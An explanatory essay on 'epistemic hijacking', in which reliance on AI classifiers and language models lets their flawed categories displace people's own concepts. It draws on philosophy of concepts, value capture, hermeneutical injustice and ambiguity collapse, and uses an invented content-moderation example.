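# Epistemic hijacking: how reliance on AI classification can displace human concepts and judgements

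## What epistemic hijacking is

Epistemic hijacking occurs when someone who relies on an automated system lets the system's defective way of sorting cases override their own, without having judged it to be better. The systems in question are classifiers: programs that assign a label or a score to a case, such as "spam" to an e-mail or "high risk" to a loan applicant. The term is not an established one. Philosophers and computer scientists have described much of what it covers under other names. (Linguistic hijacking, the misuse of a political word such as "racist" in ways that bend its meaning towards the interests of a dominant group, is a separate idea.)

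Earlier classifiers handled a few narrow labels. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can apply almost any word to almost anything, and people now ask them to. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) gives several examples. To comply with a law against library books that depict "sex acts", a school district in Iowa used ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its whole catalogue instead of reviewing each book by hand. Online platforms use language models to decide which posts are "hate speech", and some judges have consulted them on the ordinary meaning of legal terms. The librarian, the moderator and the judge all had some idea of what the word meant before they asked a model.

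That idea is a concept, which a person uses to sort cases, draw inferences and give reasons when applying a word such as "threat" or "qualified". A category is only the set of cases that a person or a system puts under one label, together with the rule or habit that puts them there, so every classifier has categories.

### How a classifier produces a label

A classifier gives a case a score and then turns the score into a label. A very simple classifier for online posts, with invented numbers, might give "kill" a weight of 2.5, "you" 0.4, "lol" −0.8, and nearly every other word zero. It adds up the weights of the words in a post, subtracts a fixed 1.5 because most posts are harmless, and converts the total z into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). "I will kill you lol" has a total of 0.6 and a score of 0.65. "I know which school your daughter goes to" contains no weighted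 word, so it has a total of −1.5 and a score of 0.18. The program then compares each score with a cut-off, called the decision threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it labels the joke a "threat" but not the menacing sentence.

Developers collect labelled posts, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the scores match those labels as closely as possible. A score of 0.65 estimates how likely a post like this one was to carry the label "threat" in the training data. Often developers have no labels for the thing they care about, so they use a measurable proxy label, such as whether other users reported the post. A classifier trained on reports estimates how likely a post is to be reported, even if its designers call the output something else.

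Modern classifiers take in whole passages and hold millions or billions of weights, so they do much better than a word count, but scores and thresholds work in the same way. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. A user who asks it "Is this post a threat? Answer yes or no" gets a word picked according to those probabilities, and normally sees neither a score nor a threshold. (Many current models write out some reasoning first, and the probabilities then depend on that text as well.)

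Lowering the threshold adds posts to the "threat" pile in order of their scores, without changing their ranking. Changing the weights reorders the posts, so some that ranked near the bottom may move to the top, even if the pile stays the same size. Either way, a user who sees only the label cannot tell a close call from an easy one, since scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both produce the label "threat". Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "loss of residuals" for one version of this, in which a model forces borderline or misfitting cases into a crisp label and the grey zone disappears.

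### The four conditions

A case counts as epistemic hijacking if four things are true of it:

1. The user already has a concept for the cases in question.
2. The system sorts some of those cases differently under the same label.
3. The system's category serves the user's purpose worse than the user's own does.
4. The user gives way to the system's category without having judged it to be better.

AI classification can only override a concept that a person already has. New technology often leaves people without one. *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology* calls this a "conceptual gap", in which we lack the concepts we would need to describe or evaluate a new artefact. Someone who first meets the phrase "bot-like behaviour" on a dashboard, and learns what it covers by watching which accounts receive it, may well end up with a bad category, but it has not replaced a better one. The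 line between having a concept and lacking one is blurry in practice, since people usually have some idea of what a word means, and a trainee's half-formed concept might be easier to override than a veteran's.

If the user and the system sort cases the same way, reliance saves time and displaces nothing. Agreement on past cases is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because two rules can pick out the same posts for years and then diverge when the slang changes. A shared label also makes a difference easy to miss. If a tool shows a "toxicity score" next to a moderator's own verdict of "threat", she can see that the two categories differ, but this is harder to notice when both are called "threat". The categories can differ in two ways, which correspond to a distinction Gur-Arieh and colleagues draw between ambiguity and vagueness. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it can mean physical, emotional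 or reputational harm. "Tall" is vague because it has one meaning but no particular height at which it starts to apply. A system may therefore use a different meaning from its user's, or the same meaning with a different threshold.

A change counts as hijacking only if the system's category is worse, so improvements are excluded. If a classifier catches veiled threats that a moderator had been overlooking, and she picks up the habit without reflection, she has been lucky rather than hijacked. This condition is the easiest of the four to dispute, because whether a category is worse depends on the purpose it is used for. A platform's lawyers may want every post with violent vocabulary removed, while a moderator wants to protect people from harm, so a category that suits the lawyers can fail the moderator. People also can't always state their purposes. Kazankov (2025) takes the function of a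 concept to be the effects that motivate a group, often implicitly, to keep using an expression.

Richardson (2024), in *Value Magnetism*, rejects the view that our goals, interests and purposes determine which concepts we ought to use, on the ground that some disputes about concepts depend on factors partly independent of our values. If Richardson is right, a concept can be worse without being worse for the user's purpose. For example, a poor concept of a threat might suit a moderator whose only aim is to empty her queue by five o'clock. The definition does not solve this problem. It takes the purpose as given and depends on how well each category serves it, which other people can at least check.

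Finally, suppose that a moderator reviews the posts on which she and the classifier disagree, decides that the classifier is right, and changes her practice. Even if she is wrong about the concept, it has not been hijacked, because she revised it deliberately. Philosophers call the deliberate revision of concepts conceptual engineering. They usually describe it as repairing a deficient concept, but Hopster and Löhr (2023), in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology*, argue that people often do it to adapt a concept to changed circumstances, including new technology.

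People rarely judge the concepts they acquire. Children adopt their parents' words, and adults pick up usage from colleagues without noticing. So adopting a concept without reflection cannot be a fault in itself. It becomes a fault when the user already had a better concept and gave it up for the new one.

### An invented example

A moderator reads 100 posts on her own and marks 20 of them as threats. A classifier marks 30 of the same posts, including 15 of hers. They therefore disagree on 20 posts, 5 that only she marked and 15 that only the classifier marked. Suppose her 5 are veiled threats, like the sentence about the daughter's school, and the classifier's 15 are violent exaggeration between friends. Her job is to protect people from real danger, and the classifier's category is worse for that purpose than hers.

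Her employer puts the classifier's labels on her screen, and for months she mostly accepts them. She never sits down to compare the two ways of sorting. Then the classifier goes away, and she works alone through 100 new posts with the same mix. If she marks 20, the natural reading is that she had only complied while the labels were in front of her. If she marks 27, something has stayed with her. This is carry-over, a change in a person's judgements that remains after the system has gone. (With a real moderator, one batch would prove little. Someone who marks a fifth of all posts in the long run will mark 27 or more in about one random batch of 100 in eighteen. In the example, assume that the batches match closely enough to exclude this.)

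Carry-over varies in depth. The shallowest effect is a changed judgement, where she labels a particular post differently than she would have on her own. If her threshold changes, she still ranks posts the same way but starts saying "threat" at a lower point on the scale. If her concept changes, she has a different view of what makes a post a threat, and she draws different inferences and gives different reasons. The table shows three ways her later session might go.

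| Kind of post | Posts in the batch | She marks, at first | Classifier marks | Later, lower threshold | Later, changed concept | Later, changed concept, old count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open threats | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Veiled threats | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Vague menace ("he'd better watch himself") | 10 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Violent exaggeration | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 12 | 5 |
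| Everything else | 55 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 30 | 27 | 27 | 20 |

With a lower threshold, she marks the 20 posts she used to mark and seven more that she had always placed just below the line. With a changed concept, she also marks 27, but she now lets the veiled threats through and marks most of the jokes. In the last column, she marks exactly 20 again even though her concept has changed. An observer who has only the count therefore can't tell whether her concept has changed, and reading "20" as mere compliance was an assumption. Looking at which posts she marked lets the observer tell the three outcomes apart.

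The posts she flags will not always show whether her concept or only her threshold has changed. If she had always regarded violent exaggeration as the closest thing to a real threat, a lower threshold would be enough to make her flag the jokes. Asking her why can help. We would expect a moderator with her old concept and a lower threshold to say, "Probably a joke, but I'd rather be safe." If she treats "It says *kill*" as a sufficient reason, that suggests she now sorts posts by vocabulary. People can make up reasons after the fact, so a stated reason is most useful when it predicts what she does next, such as whether she would allow the same joke without the violent word.

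Hijacking does not require the deepest of these effects. During the months when she let the classifier decide which posts were threats, its category overrode hers, even if she went straight back to her old practice afterwards. If she had instead clicked "agree" on her employer's orders while privately thinking the labels silly, her judgement would never have given way. A later count of 20 is compatible with either case.

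### Automation bias and deference

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output despite other available evidence against it. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it more briefly as over-trusting automated recommendations. It concerns outputs, so it can occur even when the user and the system agree completely about what a label means. A radiologist who has the same category of tumour as a detection program may still accept its wrong reading of a scan that she would have read correctly alone, but the program's category has not displaced hers. The moderator who marks 27 posts after the classifier has gone is not showing automation bias, because there is no output to accept.

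Automation bias is still a plausible route into hijacking, since a person who accepts hundreds of labels without checking them is practising the tool's way of sorting. It may not be the only route, because even a moderator who thinks poorly of the tool could conceivably pick up its way of applying labels just from reading them all day.

*Epistemological Fault Lines* distinguishes automation bias from another mistake, treating a system as an expert when it is not one. It is often sensible to defer to genuine experts, letting their judgement settle a question or their usage settle what a word means. A patient who calls a mark on her skin a melanoma because a dermatologist does has given up her own way of classifying it. She is right to do so, because she has good reason to think that the dermatologist's category serves her purpose better than hers. She does not need to know how the dermatologist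 tells a melanoma from a mole. Her indirect judgement about whose category is better is enough for this not to count as hijacking.

The same can hold for a machine. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports an argument by Hauswald that AI can be an epistemic authority in a functional sense, because the asymmetry of knowledge, the opacity and the deference resemble those found with human authorities. A moderator with good evidence that a classifier finds dangerous posts better than she does may reasonably defer to it. But a reported accuracy of 95 per cent may not be such evidence. Developers usually calculate accuracy by comparing the classifier's output with labels that they held back from training. If those labels record user reports, the figure measures how well the classifier predicts reports, which gives her no reason to prefer the classifier's category of threat to her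 own. Many people also do not look for evidence before deferring. The same paper cites Kapania and colleagues (2022), who found that users in India often treat AI judgements as correct and safe regardless of the stakes.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) suggests why users may judge machines less well than they judge human experts. Human experts hesitate, show doubt and have reasons that others can examine, but users see none of this in a system that returns only a verdict. Because such systems usually succeed, users may also assume that the verdict already takes their own reasons into account. The paper applies this to preemptionism, the view that an authority's belief should replace a layperson's own reasons rather than be added to them. Critics of that view object that people must give up their own grounds in favour of the authority's. *Epistemic Deference to AI* argues that with an opaque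 system, people give up their grounds and receive none in exchange, as when a doctor stops considering her own medical reasoning once the machine has produced an answer. She may still be right to defer if the machine has a good enough record on the outcomes she cares about, but she has given up her best means of noticing when that record worsens.

### Value capture

In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) tells a story about a relative who went on a long European holiday with two friends, John and Shelley. John and Shelley both wore Fitbits, devices that count steps. They would not go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not met the day's step goal. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than the things they were missing.

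This is value capture, in which a person with rich and subtle values enters a social environment that presents simplified, usually numerical, versions of them, and those versions come to dominate the person's practical reasoning. In a podcast interview in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen lists technologies alongside institutions as places where it happens. Nguyen's explanation is that crisp expressions of value have a competitive advantage, both in private thought and in justifying oneself to others. For example, walking ten thousand steps is easier to defend as a goal than having a good evening.

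Value capture closely resembles epistemic hijacking. Hijacking requires that people give way unreflectively, and Nguyen's definition of value capture similarly excludes metrics that people use "under full reflective control", choosing and adjusting them in light of their richer values. The harm is similar too. Nguyen argues that people whose values have been captured stop adjusting those values in response to their own experience, and a moderator who accepts ready-made labels likewise stops refining her concept on hard cases.

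Value capture changes what a person pursues, whereas epistemic hijacking changes what a person counts as an instance of something. A moderator whose bonus depends on the number of posts she removes may come to care about removals for their own sake and still know which posts are threats. The moderator in the invented example cares about protecting people as much as before, but lets the veiled threats through. The two are harder to separate when the words are evaluative. Gur-Arieh and colleagues retell Nguyen's account of American law schools. Before one ranking became dominant, applicants typically read about the schools' missions, visited campuses and worked out what they valued in a legal education. Afterwards they could rely on the ranking and never ask what "best" meant to them. That looks like a change in both their values and their concept of a good law school.

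Another related concept is "value judgment distortion", one of the patterns that *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines in conversations between people and chatbots. It includes cases in which a user adopts a confident moral evaluation from the AI "without critical engagement". Both concepts involve a lack of scrutiny, but value judgment distortion depends on whether the resulting judgement reflects the user's authentic values, not on whether a category is a bad way to sort cases.

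### Hermeneutical injustice

Hermeneutical injustice is a lack of shared concepts that leaves people unable to make sense of their own experience. ("Hermeneutical" means "having to do with interpretation".) The idea comes from Miranda Fricker, who argues in *Powerlessness and Social Interpretation* (2006) that unequal power can prejudice how a society understands social experience, which wrongs some groups in a distinctive way. *Whose Hermeneutical Marginalization* quotes her later definition, in which the victim fails to make a significant social experience intelligible to herself or others, and a significant cause is hermeneutical marginalisation, roughly the victim's exclusion from making shared meanings.

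Falbo (2022), in *Hermeneutical Injustice*, retells Fricker's central case. Carmita Wood left her job because of a professor's conduct that we would now call sexual harassment. The concept was not yet widely understood, and the forms for unemployment insurance did not include it. Wood wrote that she had left for "personal reasons", and the office denied her claim. The main difference between her case and hijacking is that a victim of hijacking already has the concept that someone in Wood's position lacks.

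This difference is less clear than it first appears. *'Just The Facts'* reports Maitra's objection that people at the time did have words for what happened to women like Wood, such as "flirting", but those words made the conduct sound harmless. Falbo generalises the point, arguing that besides gaps there is "positive hermeneutical injustice", in which distorting concepts crowd out, defeat or pre-empt a more accurate one that people already have. Falbo's example is the "golden boy", the successful young white man whom everyone takes to be morally beyond reproach. People who see a man this way cannot bring themselves to apply the concept *rapist* to him even when he is one. Dular, whom *'Just The Facts'* also discusses, argues that a bad concept can damage a good one by changing how people understand it. For example, people who accept "reverse racism" as real come to think of racism as individual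 prejudice and lose sight of the systemic injustice.

Falbo and Dular come closer to epistemic hijacking than anyone else in this literature, since in their cases a worse concept corrupts a better one or stops people from using it. But they write about concepts that a whole society shares, that oppression has shaped, and that harm marginalized people. Hijacking can happen to just one person, who may well be the powerful party. In the moderation example, the moderator no longer understands that the post is a threat, although the woman whose daughter's school appears in it understands this perfectly well.

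Some philosophers have begun to connect algorithms directly with hermeneutical injustice. Milano and Prunkl argue in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* that profiling can deplete the resources people need to interpret and evaluate certain experiences. In the abstract of a conference talk, Lena Wang (2026) makes the stronger claim that some machine-learning models construct revised versions of our social concepts while making predictions, and that these versions "can take the place of our own concepts".

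## Philosophical arguments that a classifier can change a concept

If Lena Wang is right that a classifier's categories can replace human concepts, there must be some way for people to acquire those categories from the program. How this could happen depends on what a concept is, and philosophers disagree about that. Some hold that people's words and thoughts get their content from the experts they defer to. Others treat a concept as a procedure for sorting things, or as a stored summary of what a person has encountered. Each view suggests a different way a classifier could change a concept. Most of these philosophers were writing about people rather than software, so applying their arguments to a moderator who uses a classifier takes extra steps, which are usually the weak part of the argument.

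### Meaning by deference

Hilary Putnam, who said he could not tell an elm from a beech, argued in the 1970s that "elm" still refers to elms when people like him use it, because they rely on others who can tell the trees apart. Tyler Burge extended the idea from words to thoughts. *Epistemic Injustice at the Conceptual Level* (O'Madagain, 2019) adapts one of Burge's cases, in which a mechanic tells his doctor that he has terrible rheumatism in his head. She replies that rheumatism is a condition of the joints, and he accepts the correction. If he had been using a private concept that covered headaches, there would have been nothing to correct. It seems more natural to say that he had the doctor's concept all along, and a false belief about it.

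In *Linguistic Hijacking*, Anderson (2020) uses Burge's idea to model how meanings change. His main example is the word "racist". He accepts a theory on which racism is a system of unequal power, so affirmative action is not racist. But some speakers call any difference in treatment by race "racist". If enough people come to defer to those speakers, the word's meaning will change.

In the model, each speaker is a node in a network. For each word, an arrow runs from each speaker to every other, weighted by the probability that the first would accept the second's view of how to use the word if they discussed it. The weights differ from word to word. Anderson might defer to a mathematician about "abelian group", for example, but not about "axolotl". Two numbers for each speaker measure how strongly they hold to each of two competing meanings, and these numbers depend on the meanings held by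 the people to whom the speaker would defer. People who defer mostly to one another form a cluster with a shared meaning. Anderson calls speakers who attract more deference than others "deference magnets". How much they attract depends on how competent they seem, which can owe as much to prestige as to knowledge. He predicts that meanings will tend to drift towards the usage of dominant groups, because people unfairly judge members of marginalised groups to be less competent with words.

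Anderson leaves the formula open. In the simplest version, each speaker's commitment to a meaning is a weighted average of everyone else's. Suppose a team of moderators all start with a commitment of 0 to the classifier's meaning of "threat", while the classifier stays at 1 because nobody retrains it. Every month, each moderator gives 90 per cent of the weight to her colleagues and 10 per cent to the classifier. After n months the team's commitment is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which passes one half in month 7 and reaches 0.9 in month 22. Giving the classifier a smaller weight delays this but doesn't prevent it. The team moves towards the classifier's meaning because the classifier's commitment is fixed, whether or not that meaning is any good. If the team also includes one senior moderator who never moves from 0, and who gets the same weight as the classifier, the others settle at one half.

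A classifier may not count as a node in Anderson's model, since the nodes are people. But only perceived competence matters in the model, and a tool with an impressive accuracy figure can seem competent. Burge, whom Anderson quotes on this point, sets a higher standard. He holds that the most competent speakers persuade other competent speakers by drawing distinctions, making a usage more precise and producing counterexamples to a proposed definition. A program that outputs only "threat" or "not a threat" draws distinctions but cannot argue for them. A chatbot can at least produce the arguments, so it is a better candidate for a magnet than an ordinary classifier.

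Another difficulty is that the moderator may defer to the tool about whether a particular post is a threat, but still defer to her colleagues or the law about what the word means. In Anderson's model, only deference about correct usage changes the network, so accepting hundreds of labels is not enough. She begins to defer about usage when a new recruit objects that a post is obviously a joke and she corrects him by pointing to the label.

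If deference shifts completely, moderators who call violent jokes "threats" are speaking truly, because the word now covers violent jokes. Anderson raises the same problem for his own case, in which people who call affirmative action racist would be speaking truly, but about something other than racism. He replies with Plunkett and Sundell's idea that people who seem to disagree about facts are often negotiating over what a word should mean. For example, two people who argue over whether a champion racehorse is an "athlete" may agree on everything about the horse. Anderson adds that changing the word does not change racism itself. Similarly, the woman whose daughter's school appears in a post is in as much danger as before, however the moderators use the word "threat", so a category can be defective even when every label it produces is true.

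### Concepts as sorting procedures

Nado (2021), in *Classification procedures as the targets of conceptual engineering*, defines a classification procedure as any procedure that lets its user sort things into those in a category and those outside it. Allen quotes this definition in *Conceptual engineering using large language models* and points out that someone who works in machine learning would recognise it as a very general description of a binary classifier. So if a concept is a classification procedure, anyone who adopts a classifier's procedure also adopts its concept.

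In October 2023, Allen built such procedures using GPT-4, then a leading language model. He gave it the name and definition of a concept and the name and description of a thing, and prompted it to write a rationale and then answer "positive" or "negative". He used three definitions of "planet" and three of "woman", and tested each on 100 entries from Wikidata, a public database, half of which Wikidata placed in the category. The model's answers differed from Wikidata's in only 18 of the 600 classifications. Allen attributed 12 of these differences to errors in Wikidata, such as a brown dwarf listed as a planet.

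These results suggest that a language model can follow a definition given in words. That is roughly the reverse of hijacking, in which the person ends up following the model. But two details of the test affect what a user would learn from the model. Allen's instructions told the model to answer "negative" if it lacked the information to be sure, so it had to put every unclear case outside the category, which the definitions did not require. And in three of the 18 disagreements, Allen judged that the model's answer did not fit its rationale, so a user who learned from the rationale would have learned a rule that the model had not followed.

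The main problem with the argument is that it makes changing a concept too easy. Reading the label on the screen is also a procedure that sorts posts into two groups, so by this reasoning the moderator acquires a new concept of a threat when she starts relying on the tool and gets her old one back when she stops. It is more natural to say that she has borrowed a category. Nado also claims only that conceptual engineers should aim to build or change such procedures, which is weaker than claiming that a concept is nothing more than a procedure. Allen lists several rival views of what conceptual engineers target, including people's mental prototypes and norms about what a speaker is entitled to infer. If these norms are part of a concept, copying how a classifier sorts posts is not enough to acquire its concept, because someone could do so and still draw her old conclusions.

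### Concepts as records of experience

A classifier might also change a concept without anyone deferring to it. Neufeld (2024), in *Engineering Social Concepts*, describes a tradition in psychology, going back to Eleanor Rosch, on which concepts mirror the patterns in what people perceive. A feature becomes typical of a category if members of the category are likely to have it (high P(feature | category)) or if things with the feature are likely to belong to the category (high P(category | feature)). The feature then comes to mind by default when people think about the category.

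Neufeld uses the concept *pitbull* to ask whether deliberate reform of concepts can work. If most pit bulls that people meet or read about are aggressive, aggressiveness becomes part of the concept. A campaigner might persuade people to think of the dogs as friendly, but on this view the concept will soon revert unless what people see changes too. The same reasoning applies to a classifier, because it can change the pattern people see by choosing or labelling what they are shown, even if the world stays the same.

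The 100 invented posts from earlier show how. We assume that every open threat and every violent exaggeration contains violent words, and that no other post does.

| What the moderator sees | Threats that contain violent words | Posts with violent words that are threats |
|---|---|---|
| All posts, judged by her | 15 of 20 (75%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Only the posts that the classifier flags, judged by her | 15 of 15 (100%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
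| All posts, with the classifier's labels | 30 of 30 (100%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |

In the middle row she still makes every judgement herself, but the five veiled threats never reach her, so every threat she sees contains violent words. If concepts follow experience, she will gradually come to think of violent language as part of what a threat is, and may overlook a veiled threat if one does reach her. This case is awkward for the definition of hijacking because she has given way to a category that she may not know exists. The effect is stronger in the bottom row, where she learns from the labels, because violent words and "threats" now coincide exactly.

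Neufeld thinks this account is incomplete. If it were complete, the effect should fade once she goes back to an unfiltered queue, at least if she learns that the veiled threats are threats. But in Neufeld's view, concepts also contain beliefs about what causes what. In an experiment by Frank Keil, children and adults heard about a horse that doctors had altered, by surgery and training, until it looked and behaved like a zebra. They still judged it to be a horse. Similarly, one person may believe that pit bulls are aggressive by nature, and another that irresponsible owners make them so. Both beliefs fit the same statistics, but the first person will tend to favour banning the breed and the second rules for owners.

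This limits how much a filter can change a concept. A moderator who thinks that a post is threatening because its author means harm and knows where to find the victim will see violent words as an unreliable symptom, however often they appear. But Neufeld argues that a change in someone's causal beliefs can last even when the statistics stay the same. If so, a tool that explains its labels ("flagged for violent language") might do more lasting damage than one that hides posts without explanation.

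### Engineering or discovery

Wang (2026) goes further than any of these arguments by calling the models themselves conceptual engineers. Critics usually complain that a biased model repeats and strengthens existing prejudices about a group. Wang adds that a model can change how a group is represented, because unavoidable trade-offs in building it make the social concepts it constructs differ from human ones. She also thinks a model can change the groups themselves, since people who come to think of themselves in new terms may become different people.

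"Engineering" is a strong word for what a classifier does to a concept. *Recent work in the theory of conceptual engineering* (Koch, Löhr and Pinder, 2023) describes a view on which a philosopher who argues that state-sponsored cyberattacks are acts of war may be proposing which concept of war we should have. Using a model to predict who will repay a loan involves no such proposal about the concept of a reliable person. The model may still produce a revised category, and people may adopt it, but nobody has offered it to them as a revision. This makes hijacking worse, because a proposal would at least give people an occasion to judge the new category.

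Wang assumes that when a model's category differs from ours, the model has revised our concept. *The End of Vagueness* (Kerr and Scharp 2022) suggests that the model's category might instead match what our word meant all along. The paper discusses epistemicism, the theory that vague words have sharp borders which nobody can know. Epistemicists hold that the way people use "heap" fixes the exact minimum number of grains in a heap, but that we will never find out what that number is.

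Timothy Williamson, the theory's best-known defender, gives several reasons why we cannot know where a word's border lies. Nobody can survey all the uses of a word. Slightly different usage would have put the border somewhere else, so even a correct guess would be right only by luck. We also don't know how usage determines meaning, and usage is full of mistakes, as when people misjudge whether someone is thin. Kerr and Scharp reply that companies that collect data for advertising now record language on an enormous scale and have the machine learning to process it. They also argue that the remaining worries are mistaken about which usage matters. Linguists base their theories of meaning mainly on judgements about which sentences follow from, contradict or mean the same as others, and those judgements don't change when a few people misjudge who is thin. Kerr and Scharp conclude that an epistemicist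 should say that vagueness is coming to an end. They themselves prefer to say that the borders are knowable after all.

The second half of their reply is less convincing than the first. Everyone agrees that if a man buttered the bread in the kitchen at midnight, then he buttered it in the kitchen. They would agree wherever the border between kitchen and hallway lay, so their agreement does not help us locate that border. Kerr and Scharp answer that theories of meaning do assign each word a definite set of things. But a theory can assign some set to "lavender" without specifying which walls are in it.

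Kerr and Scharp's argument is still useful for thinking about hijacking. They imagine an app called the "Ultimate Dictionary", which a user can point at a wall to ask whether it is mauve. If the app worked out the border of "mauve" from how people use the word, a user who changed her mind to match its answer would be correcting a mistake about her own word. If its developers had instead trained it on paint companies' colour names, the same answer could lead her away from what the word means. Classifiers that learn from proxy labels are like the app trained on paint names, and a decision threshold of 0.5 is a program setting, not evidence of where threats begin. Kerr and Scharp expect that people will not believe an AI about the borders of their words unless someone can explain how it works in terms they understand. That may be optimistic, given how readily the people Kapania and colleagues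 studied trusted AI judgements.

### Ambiguity collapse

Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the most detailed account of what goes wrong when a language model settles the meaning of a word. They define ambiguity collapse as a model picking one of a term's several legitimate readings, bypassing the people who would otherwise discuss it. Courts and dictionaries fix meanings too, but people put a vast range of questions to the same models and often accept the reply as final where they might have argued with a colleague. Court rulings also differ in that the losing side knows who decided and can usually appeal.

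Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe nine risks at three levels. Process-level risks affect how people interpret a term, output-level risks affect what reaches the user, and ecosystem-level risks build up as many people rely on the same systems. The last column of the table applies the definition of hijacking to each risk.

| Level | Risk | What happens | Is it hijacking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Deliberative closure | People stop weighing up different readings for themselves | No, but it makes hijacking easier |
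| Process | Pedagogical erosion | Learners fail to develop skill in interpretation | No, if they have no concept yet |
| Process | Displacement of interpretive authority | The power to settle meanings passes from accountable people to developers | Not by itself |
| Output | Epistemic narrowing | Other readings, or borderline cases, drop out of sight | Sometimes |
| Output | Normative smuggling | The model's criteria replace the user's and look neutral | Yes, if they serve the user worse |
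| Ecosystem | Interpretive lock-in | An early reading hardens into the default | Not for people who never knew another |
| Ecosystem | Monoculture | Different systems all settle on the same reading | No, but it spreads any hijacking further |
| Ecosystem | Breakdown of shared meaning | Groups unknowingly use a word differently, or lose a useful vagueness | It can be a result of hijacking |
| Ecosystem | Diminished tolerance for ambiguity | People get worse at staying undecided | No |

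Normative smuggling comes closest to epistemic hijacking. Gur-Arieh and colleagues imagine a hiring manager who asks a model which applicant is the most "qualified". The word could refer to productivity, leadership or teamwork. The model applies its own criteria and names an applicant as if "most qualified" were a plain fact. They compare this with the word "obesity", which sounds purely descriptive but carries a moral judgement about discipline. If the manager had cared most about teamwork, but let the model's ranking override this because it looked objective, her case could meet all four conditions. If she had no idea what "qualified" should mean for the job, the model filled a gap rather than displacing a concept she already had.

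Epistemic narrowing takes two forms, and only the second is hijacking. In the first, someone who asks what privacy is may hear only that it means control over one's information, and never learn that others define it as freedom from surveillance. She knows less than she might, but she has not lost a concept. The second form is the loss of residuals described earlier. The Bible, for instance, is a classic borderline case of a book that depicts "sex acts". If an Iowa librarian regarded it as borderline, and then let a model's "yes" or "no" replace her own view, she has lost a distinction she used to make, which counts as hijacking even if it concerns only one book.

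Most of the other risks involve people who have no concept to lose, or who keep the one they had. On an educational site, a chatbot playing a character from *The Great Gatsby* told its user that the green light stands for yearning and the hope of a reunion. A student who accepts this misses the chance to work out her own reading. By contrast, the slogan "we are the 99%" let people with quite different grievances march together because nobody had said exactly what it meant. If a system defines it precisely, the marchers may discover that they disagree. They would then lose their alliance, but each would still have the same concept as before.

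Lock-in can also end hijacking without repairing the damage. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a model that translates a deliberately ambiguous phrase into one fixed expression, which later editions copy. The first editor to accept the translation may have recognised the ambiguity. Readers of the later editions never see it, so they have no concept for the translation to override. Over a generation, the displaced concept can disappear.

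Ambiguity collapse and hijacking can each occur without the other, since collapse requires a term with several legitimate readings and hijacking requires a worse category. A model may apply a reading that is just as good as the user's, which is collapse without hijacking. Hijacking can occur without collapse when a classifier gets a clear term wrong and its user comes to make the same mistake.

### Concept or application

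All these arguments face an objection from Löhr (2023), who asks in *Do socially disruptive technologies really change our concepts or just our conceptions?* whether new technology changes our concepts or only how we apply them. The moderator who flags jokes may still have the same concept of a threat and have only become worse at applying it.

The objection is strongest against the argument from deference. The mechanic with the headache had the ordinary concept of rheumatism and applied it wrongly. By the same reasoning, the moderator has the ordinary concept of a threat as long as she would accept correction from ordinary speakers, so a classifier could change her concept only by changing whom she defers to. Against the argument from sorting procedures, the objection is that a way of applying a concept is not the concept. The psychological account has the best answer. Neufeld uses "concept"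 for the information that people retrieve by default when they think about a category. Learning how many tables exist would not change someone's concept of a table, but ceasing to think of tables as having legs would. In this sense, a moderator who automatically looks for violent words has a different concept, and anyone who insists that only her "conception" has changed is using "concept" in another sense.

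Löhr proposes looking at the inferences that connect concepts instead of counting individual concepts. Suppose that the moderator used to conclude from "this is a threat" that somebody was in danger, and would alert her supervisor at once. After months of flagged jokes, she no longer draws that conclusion. The link between her concepts of threat and danger has weakened, and this matters whether or not we say that "threat" now expresses a new concept. A colleague might flag exactly the same posts but still alert the supervisor every time. She has kept the link and is wrongly applying the word to jokes.

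Even if the objection succeeds, the problem remains. Lalumera (2023), in *Conceptual Engineering of Medical Concepts*, argues that conceptual engineering in medicine should target experts' conceptions, which they write into guidelines and which affect research and policy. A faulty conception of a disease in a guideline will harm patients whether or not the concept has changed. The moderator's case also showed that hijacking does not require a changed concept.

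Löhr's question comes from the literature on conceptual disruption, which *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies* defines as a challenge to the meaning of a concept that may lead people to revise it. Such a challenge is often easy to notice. When mechanical ventilators first kept hearts beating in patients whose brains had stopped working, doctors had to ask whether those patients were dead. A classifier's label tends to prevent this hesitation because it already gives an answer. The closest idea to hijacking in this literature is "conceptual misalignment", where an existing concept seems to fit a new technology, but using it does not express the values people would endorse on reflection.

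### When giving way is rational

None of this shows that people should resist a classifier. Preemptionists about AI argue from track records that a sufficiently reliable system's verdict should replace the user's own reasons. Suppose that a classifier is right about 90 per cent of posts and a moderator about 70 per cent, and that their mistakes are independent. Then the classifier is right and she is wrong in 27 per cent of all posts, and the reverse is true in 7 per cent. If she always follows the classifier, she will be right 90 per cent of the time. If she follows it in a random half of their disagreements, she will be right 80 per cent of the time. She can beat the classifier only if she can tell in which disagreements she is right.

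Benjamin Lange, in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks that she sometimes can. On his "total evidence view", the system's output is one reason among the user's others, though often a weighty one. He names four situations in which the user should withhold or reconsider deference:

- the question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system;
- there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors;
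- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
- the user has reasons of her own that the system has plausibly not considered.

Otherwise, she should defer. Lange argues that this keeps experts in practice, since they have to stay alert for exceptions, and that it gives human oversight a purpose apart from any moral one. He also thinks few current systems would qualify as authorities, though medical imaging tools with a narrow task and rigorous clinical testing come close.

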